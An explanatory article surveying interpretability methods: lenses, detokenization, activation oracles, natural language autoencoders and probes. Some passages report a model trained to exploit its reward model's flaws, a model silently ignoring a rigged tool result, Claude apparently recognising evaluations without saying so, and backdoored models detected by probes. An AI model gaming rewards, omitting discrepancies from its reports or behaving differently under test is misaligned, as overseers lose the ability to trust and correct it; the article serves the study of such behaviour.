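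Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this word most reliably on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost none of the words on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

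The order was reversed for predicting the next token, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst. In the early layers, however, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input and so contains no information about the text.

The researchers also changed the hidden states. Each token has a direction in the Jacobian lens. They measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and let the model continue. Its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one hidden step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

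The direction for "ant" might contain part of the direction for "6", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate words with swapping the answers directly. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

The results varied a good deal by topic. In another test, the researchers used the same swap for several questions. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swapping countries worked best, and swapping number words worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them don't line up with the tokens.

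### What the words leave out

The Jacobian lens translates only a small part of a hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states as sums of token directions and found that about 25 directions were typically active at once. Together, these directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. The lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

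This small part has a large influence on what the model says. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part made up of token directions, which accounts for 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the first part of another item's vector brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change using the remainder.

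Other tasks hardly depend on the representations that the lens reads as words. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. So a word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

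A list of words also has no grammar. If the lens gives "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can guess how they are related, but the list would be the same if the model had connected them differently. Gurnee and colleagues say that they could not make sense of some lists.

They also tested inputs between two tokens. They replaced the name of a country in an ordinary sentence with a blend of the embeddings of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one of them and then switched abruptly to the other. So the network turned the point halfway between two country names back into one of the names rather than something in between. The experiment covered 16 pairs of single-token country names, and other kinds of words may behave differently.

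### Words split into several tokens

Modern tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". The output matrix then has no row for "unhappiness" that a reader could use to check whether the model represents it.

The model seems to put such words back together. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether hidden states distinguish real words from scrambled ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then classified the state at the last token of each word or nonword using the labels of the most similar states. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the classifier was 89% accurate at layer 13. It was only 61% accurate at the second-to-last token, so the difference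 appears mainly once the word is complete.

They then split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". To check whether the state at "ts" had become similar to the vector for "cats", they used a variant of the logit lens that compares hidden states with the input embeddings instead of the output rows. At layer 15, the original word was the closest match for more than 80% of the split words. When they added typos instead, the model's states still matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

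A word that always takes several tokens has no vector of its own to compare with a hidden state. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state at the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the model couldn't repeat the word from any layer's hidden state. They suggest that the model may lack complete representations of these words, but the test may also have missed some representations.

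In the first two layers, the last token drew more heavily on the earlier pieces of its word than a single-token word drew on the tokens before it. In later layers, it drew on them less. For 85% of the words, a feed-forward network then added a vector related to the whole word before the word could be read from the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as retrieval from an inner lexicon. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2024), who found that models "forget" the preceding tokens of a multi-token word or name once they have processed it. The last token may therefore be the only place where a lens can read the whole word.

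*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the start of this process in twelve models, using English words of two to six tokens. In layer 1, a few attention heads pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last token's own vector. The process takes place mainly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers, and the depth depends on how the model represents word order. The paper describes the combination in layer 1 as a continuous transformation, which sounds less like looking up a word in a list, though Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), researchers can understand some aspects of the process from the parameters alone, without running the model.

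### Concepts without a token

A model can reassemble a word that was split into several tokens, but a lens can't show the whole word because it can only rank the tokens in its vocabulary. In one test, Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and the Jacobian lens ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" near the top of its list. Someone who saw only "black" would probably think of the colour.

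Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word but never contain it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, and computed a direction for the word:

t_w = (Σ + λI)^-1 (μ_w − μ)

μ is the average over all the words, so subtracting it leaves what is particular to w. Σ describes how the states vary in general, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

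This template lens gave "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens gave fragments. When the researchers swapped the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. The Jacobian lens found fewer of the longer intermediate concepts, while the template lens did about equally well on concepts from one to four tokens long.

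But someone has to choose the list of words in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model. The template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A few words also ranked near the top for many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them from the list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed vocabulary by training a model to describe hidden states in free text.

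### Learned prompts and recovered prompts

Nearest words are a particularly poor guide to vectors that come from training rather than from text, such as those in a continuous prompt. A continuous prompt is a short series of vectors that researchers place before a text to make a frozen language model perform a task. They adjust the vectors with gradient descent. Each vector has a nearest token, so one could try to read the prompt as a sentence.

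Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the words nearest to a continuous prompt can misrepresent what the prompt does. They trained continuous prompts to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings of a text of their choice, which could describe a different or even contradictory task. The resulting prompts performed within about 2% of the best continuous prompts of the same length.

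This is possible because small changes add up when a vector has many units. Suppose an embedding has 1,600 units and a score depends on each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Moving every unit by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 1,600 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 8 to it. The vector moves a distance of only 0.01 × √1,600 = 0.4, so its nearest token may stay the same.

By contrast, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that two different ordinary prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden states in a transformer, either at random initialization or after training. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts did. The paper also presents a method that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states.

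The method recovers the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so one can try tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the same search on the second state finds the second token, and so on. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million attempts, whereas the number of possible prompts has 95 digits. The method requires the model's parameters and accurate copies of the hidden states.

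The two results are compatible. Recovery works because an ordinary prompt comes from a list of possible texts, so a search can compute each candidate's hidden states and compare them with the given ones. A continuous prompt isn't on the list, so the search can't find it. Successful recovery means that the hidden states still determine every word of the input, but a researcher usually has the input already and wants to know what the model did with it.

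### Reasoning in text and in vectors

When a language model writes out its reasoning, it has to express each step in tokens from its vocabulary, because the next position receives only the chosen token's embedding as input. A choice among 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits, far less than a hidden state of 1,600 numbers could. Later positions can still use the hidden states of earlier positions through attention, but only at later layers. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a model can extend a chain of computation beyond its number of layers only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

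This limit makes the reasoning easier for people to follow, because the intermediate results are in words. Models also appear to depend on the written steps. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position, across a range of layers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. Its score fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states.

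But the text a model writes isn't a complete record of its computation. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, while the text contained only the sentence about the painting. A model's written explanation could omit a decisive step in the same way.

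In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to reason without writing out its intermediate steps. Instead of choosing a token, the model used its last hidden state directly as the next input, and repeated this several times before writing an answer. This method did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, but worse on school maths problems.

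The output matrix can partly decode the vectors. One problem asked how far someone runs in a week with three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The first vector gave high scores to "180" and "9", which are the first intermediate results of two routes to the answer, 3 × 180 and 9 × 60. A written solution would have to start with one of them, so the vector seems to have represented both routes at once. This is only one example, though, and its intermediate results are short numbers that are easy to recognise.

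Later work on ordinary models suggests that lenses can also follow longer calculations that a model doesn't write out. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the Jacobian lens's list one after another in Claude Opus 4.5. They intervened on the hidden states and found that the model used these numbers at the same depths. However, they suggest that Claude's hidden states may be so easy to translate into words because Claude can only produce words. Training a model to pass vectors to itself does less to keep those vectors close to the vocabulary. As long as the final answers remained correct, the model could develop its own code for the intermediate steps, like that of a selector and predictor trained together.

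## Describing hidden states in sentences

A sentence can state how concepts are connected, unlike a lens's list of words, so researchers have also had language models describe hidden states in free text. For most hidden states, nobody has a correct description to compare these descriptions with.

### Inserting a hidden state into a prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. A researcher copies a hidden state from a model as it processes a text, then gives the model a second prompt, such as a request to explain a placeholder word. The copied state replaces the placeholder's vector, and the model answers as if the state stood for a word. Kaplan and colleagues used this method to have a model repeat a word from the hidden state at the word's last token.

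In ordinary use, a model never receives a state from a later layer as input, and its answers about such states are often poor. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares several methods on questions about short texts that the answering model cannot see. On factual questions, such as a person's profession, the answers from Patchscopes and SelfIE overlapped with the correct ones by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, reached 0.20.

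### Training on questions with known answers

LatentQA takes hidden states from conversations in which researchers already know something about the model's behaviour. In one example, the user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes. The model being trained receives the hidden state and the question but not the conversation.

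In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added training on classification tasks and on predicting the text around a hidden state, and each addition improved the results. They call the trained models activation oracles. In one test, they used a model trained to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the model's goal.

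Such training can only cover questions for which researchers have labelled answers. They can label a hidden state with the topic of a conversation, but they have no correct answer for why a model ignored a calculator's output. An oracle has to generalise from questions with known answers to questions without them.

An oracle can also be right by recovering the preceding words from the hidden state and answering from those words alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, descriptions of hidden states add nothing to what a model can learn from the input text.

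The secret word is a better test because it never appears in the text, although a hint about leaves and branches might reveal it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses sets of three models that were trained differently but receive the same user message. A method that only recovered this message could not tell the three models apart.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

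### Models that explain their own computations

Other interpretability methods can supply the labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of three such methods. The first describes which inputs activate a feature. The second replaces a hidden state with one from another text, the third deletes part of the input, and both record how the output changes.

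For the first task, they trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on whole hidden states. The table gives two scores out of 100. For features, a language model judged how well each description matched the existing label. For hidden states, another model used the description to predict where similar states would occur in new texts, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

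| Model or method that wrote the descriptions | Features | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model being explained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its coordinates | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

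Llama 3.1 8B explained its own internals better than a much larger model explained them, which Li and colleagues attribute to privileged access. But a closely related model did equally well, and aligning the larger model's coordinates with Llama's nearly tripled the larger model's score on hidden states. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from using a similar internal code. The training labels also have the weaknesses of the methods that produced them. If labels describe only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, a model trained to predict them will make the same mistake.

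One model can describe the hidden states of many others if adapters convert those states into a form it can use. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a shared model with a small adapter for each source model and layer. The adapter first learns to convert hidden states into vectors from which the shared model can recover the input text, and then both learn to answer questions. When Qwen3 4B answered questions from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, its answers had an overall overlap of 0.27 with the correct ones, compared with 0.29 when Llama used its own. This is further evidence that different models hold much of the same information in different codes. However, the adapter is first trained for recovering the input text, and the questions are also about that text, so the result doesn't show that the method can report anything else about a model.

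### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no labelled questions. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser V receives a hidden state h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor R estimates h from the description alone.

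The verbaliser is a full copy of the model under study. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the state came from, followed by a learned matrix and offset that turn its last hidden state into the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared distance

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every hidden state to length one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

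FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of the list of feature activations. Using English makes training harder because the gradient cannot pass back through the verbaliser's choice of tokens, the same problem that Lei and colleagues faced with their word selector. The reconstructor can still learn by ordinary gradient steps.

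The researchers therefore train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For the open models, the method samples several descriptions of the same hidden state and compares their rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first description more probable and the last one less probable, and leaves the other two about as they were. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time.

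This process cannot start with two unmodified copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never received a hidden state as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the descriptions. This initial training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

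Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. A penalty kept the verbaliser's word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

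### Editing a plan to rhyme

Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference:

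Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's hidden state at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

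Adding Δ might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. To address this, the researchers used a prompt that asked for a random odd number, while the system instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no odd number to copy. But the model's behaviour in this set-up was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

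Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the result connects the hidden state to the choice of number, but doubt that it shows a belief, because adding Δ might work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. A further gap is that Δ depends only on the two descriptions. A successful edit therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but not that the original description was accurate. The evidence for that description would be stronger if the same edit failed at positions where the verbaliser had not mentioned a rabbit.

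### What the descriptions added to audits

The most convincing results are those where a description led researchers to something they could check separately. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

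In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also found the precomputed answer and showed that the model relied on it more than on the tool's result.

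The researchers also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scores its answers. An automated auditor had to find the common motive behind its odd habits, which included putting chocolate in recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor could not search the training data in either case.

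The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the flaws from a made-up research paper. It could have recalled the paper from its own parameters instead of reading the motive from the hidden state. An auditor may not care which happened, but this possibility makes the verbaliser's success weaker evidence about what the hidden state contained. The result also depended on the layer, as verbalisers for a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the common motive.

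### Signs that a model suspects a test

The descriptions also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without saying so. In a simulation where Claude had a chance to blackmail someone, one description contained the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of them mentioned a test. They found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

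There is no record of what the model believed to check these figures against, so the researchers changed the conditions instead. The measure tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the hidden states in a direction associated with tests. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. The experiments therefore support the claim that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not the more specific claim that the model believes it is being tested.

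If a description doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain it. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test less often than the model wrote that it did. Even descriptions at tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### False details

The descriptions contain many plainly false statements about the input text. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were related to the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on individual statements.

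In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions from the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model judge split each description into claims and compared them with the text. For each autoencoder, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet when given only the descriptions, the judge could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

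One source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two others. The verbaliser had learned from summaries whose author could see and quote the text, so it probably writes names and quotations even when the hidden state doesn't contain them.

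Although the false names are clearly errors, the 75% figure may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the preceding text, so a correct description of a hidden state that encodes an upcoming word could count as unsupported.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models. As reconstruction improved, they found that unsupported claims became more common, but the descriptions also became more useful for answering questions. The two results may differ because of the models or the judges used. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

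### Starting from false descriptions

A replication on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in summer 2026 tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers first gave every starting summary an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same in every description, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

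False statements survived training when they were useful. In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write false but related summaries of each text. They used these to warm-start one autoencoder and used ordinary summaries to warm-start a control. After the warm start, the first autoencoder had an FVE of 0.33 and the control had 0.61. By the end of reinforcement learning, they had reached 0.68 and 0.70.

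A language model judged 99.3% of the first autoencoder's claims to be implausible. In the control, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The two had nearly equal reconstruction scores, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference in plausibility.

Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false descriptions, which may account for much of the score. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, reached 0.67.

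The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic's standard set-up uses for that model. Even the control was much less accurate than the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, which made plausible claims about themes 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time. The replication shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still get a high reconstruction score, but it doesn't show how common false claims would be in a larger system.

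### Why a false sentence can give a good reconstruction

The reason is the same as for the hidden states h and Ah. Suppose a verbaliser writes "a text about dogs" for texts about dogs and "a text about cats" for texts about cats. Now swap the two descriptions, and swap the reconstructor's responses to them as well. Every description is false, and every reconstruction is the same as before. For any reversible rewriting π of the descriptions, we can define

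V'(h) = π(V(h)) and R'(z) = R(π⁻¹(z))

The two changes cancel, so R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h)), and the error therefore cannot determine which sentence is true. The starting point favours true sentences, because both models begin as copies of a language model that already uses words in their normal sense, and the warm start pairs the hidden states with mostly accurate summaries.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct content of every hidden state was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser produced false statements that the reconstruction depended on, which were private codes like those in rationale models. When Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor, the false statements had little effect on its output, but the true ones still affected it.

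The autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B passed the reconstruction test in a different way. Its score depended mostly on the general subject of a description, and a wrong name barely lowered it. When Dingeto changed single claims in the descriptions to false alternatives, the reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower limit, because the test often missed even content that the hidden state was known to contain. Paraphrasing a description had little effect, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction.

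Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It doesn't rule out a code made of false claims, because a French translation of "his real name is Kristopher Ellis" contains the same claim.

A reconstructor can therefore match a description to its hidden state without being able to detect whether the description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test with 40 conversations. The true description of a hidden state scored better than a description of a different one in all 320 comparisons. But it scored better only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description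 with one, two or four claims made false.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction error also does not reward some useful information. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description says only that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four states, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the best guess of length one still has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

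Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), the original could be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" identifies it as (1, 0). Training with this reward lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the descriptions remained about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and this reward doesn't require a description to be true either.

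Dingeto instead changed the model under study, training it to keep chosen content easy to read from its hidden states. In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers described this content correctly and used no private codes. In the language model Pythia 160M, they stated it correctly 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never before this training. The method cannot help explain a model already in use, and someone has to choose in advance which content should be readable.

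### Checking a description

An easy first check on whether a claim is true is to read the descriptions at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once, though they showed this only for claims about the input text, where they could look up the answer. Neighbouring hidden states are often similar, so a verbaliser may also repeat a mistake.

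Deleting a claim and measuring how much the reconstruction changes is a less reliable way to check whether the claim is true. On average, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but results for individual texts were too noisy to judge a particular claim. A separately trained reconstructor helps detect private codes, but it would not catch a wrong name that has no effect on the reconstruction.

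The better checks are independent of the autoencoder. The faulty training data and the traced calculation of 491 confirmed what the descriptions had suggested, and either could have contradicted it. Interventions can also test a description if researchers predict the effect in advance and compare the result with the effect of unrelated changes of the same size.

Running these checks and producing the descriptions both take work. The verbaliser generates up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer. Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot describe its own hidden trigger, although researchers can detect the trigger by analysing the model's hidden states in other ways.

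## Testing what hidden states contain and what the model uses

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. In a speech recogniser, for example, the hidden states may show whether a man or a woman is speaking, even if this makes no difference to the transcript. A lens or a written description can at best show that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model while it runs and see whether the output changes.

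### Predicting speech sounds from hidden states

A probe tests for one chosen property. Researchers freeze a trained model, collect its hidden states for inputs with known labels, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the state. The simplest probe is linear:

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row for each possible label, and b is a list of offsets. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the hidden states contain information about the property.

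Tang and colleagues trained the stages of a speech recogniser together but did not check whether its encoder still represented phonemes. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, checked this in a different recogniser, DeepSpeech2, which learns from 1,000 hours of read English to turn recordings directly into letters, without phoneme labels. They expected it to represent speech sounds anyway because, for example, it has to learn that the "g" in "bought" is silent to spell the word.

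DeepSpeech2 has two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring slices of the recording, followed by seven recurrent layers. The probe, a network with 500 hidden units, classified each frame of the TIMIT recordings as one of 60 speech sounds. At every layer, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common sound, "s", which would be right 7.25% of the time. Its accuracy rose after the first convolution, fell sharply after the second, recovered to 33.67% at the fifth recurrent layer, and fell again in the layers above.

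Belinkov and Glass suggest that the second convolution blurs the boundaries between neighbouring sounds, and that the top layers deal more with relations between distant letters. A smaller version of the recogniser got 15% of words wrong, compared with 12% for the full one, but the probe identified speech sounds more accurately from the smaller one's recurrent layers, reaching 37.77% at the best layer.

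These figures measure how much information a probe can extract from a layer, which may be less than the layer contains. A layer can't add information about the recording that was missing from all the layers below it. It can only bring information in from neighbouring frames, or rearrange it so that a probe finds it more easily. The figures also depend on the type of probe. A linear probe was less accurate overall, although it showed a similar pattern across the layers.

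### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe is also a trained network, so its accuracy depends partly on what it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech from a list of 45, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. "Apple", for example, might always be labelled a past-tense verb. No rule of language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

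The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label real parts of speech about equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing that probe to 10 units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

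Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). With random labels, its accuracy was about 71% on the first layer and 65% on the second. The first layer may therefore have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

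*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on random labels depends on more than the probe. Its own type of probe reached 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested the opposite. The hidden states may themselves make random labels learnable, because if they separate the words in the vocabulary well, even a simple classifier can assign an arbitrary label to each.

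Barez and colleagues describe an alternative by Voita and Titov (2020), who judge a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy. They consider a property more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random representations as a baseline.

A monitor can use information in a model's hidden states even if nobody knows what role that information plays in the model's computation. The survey describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took hidden states for pairs of prompts in which an assistant either admits or denies doing something dangerous, and used the average difference between them as a direction for scoring new prompts. The scores separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, although the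 pairs had contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a model depends on a property, researchers can erase the property from the hidden states and let the model continue. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with linear probes. If a probe detects the property along a direction w, they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along w:

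h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

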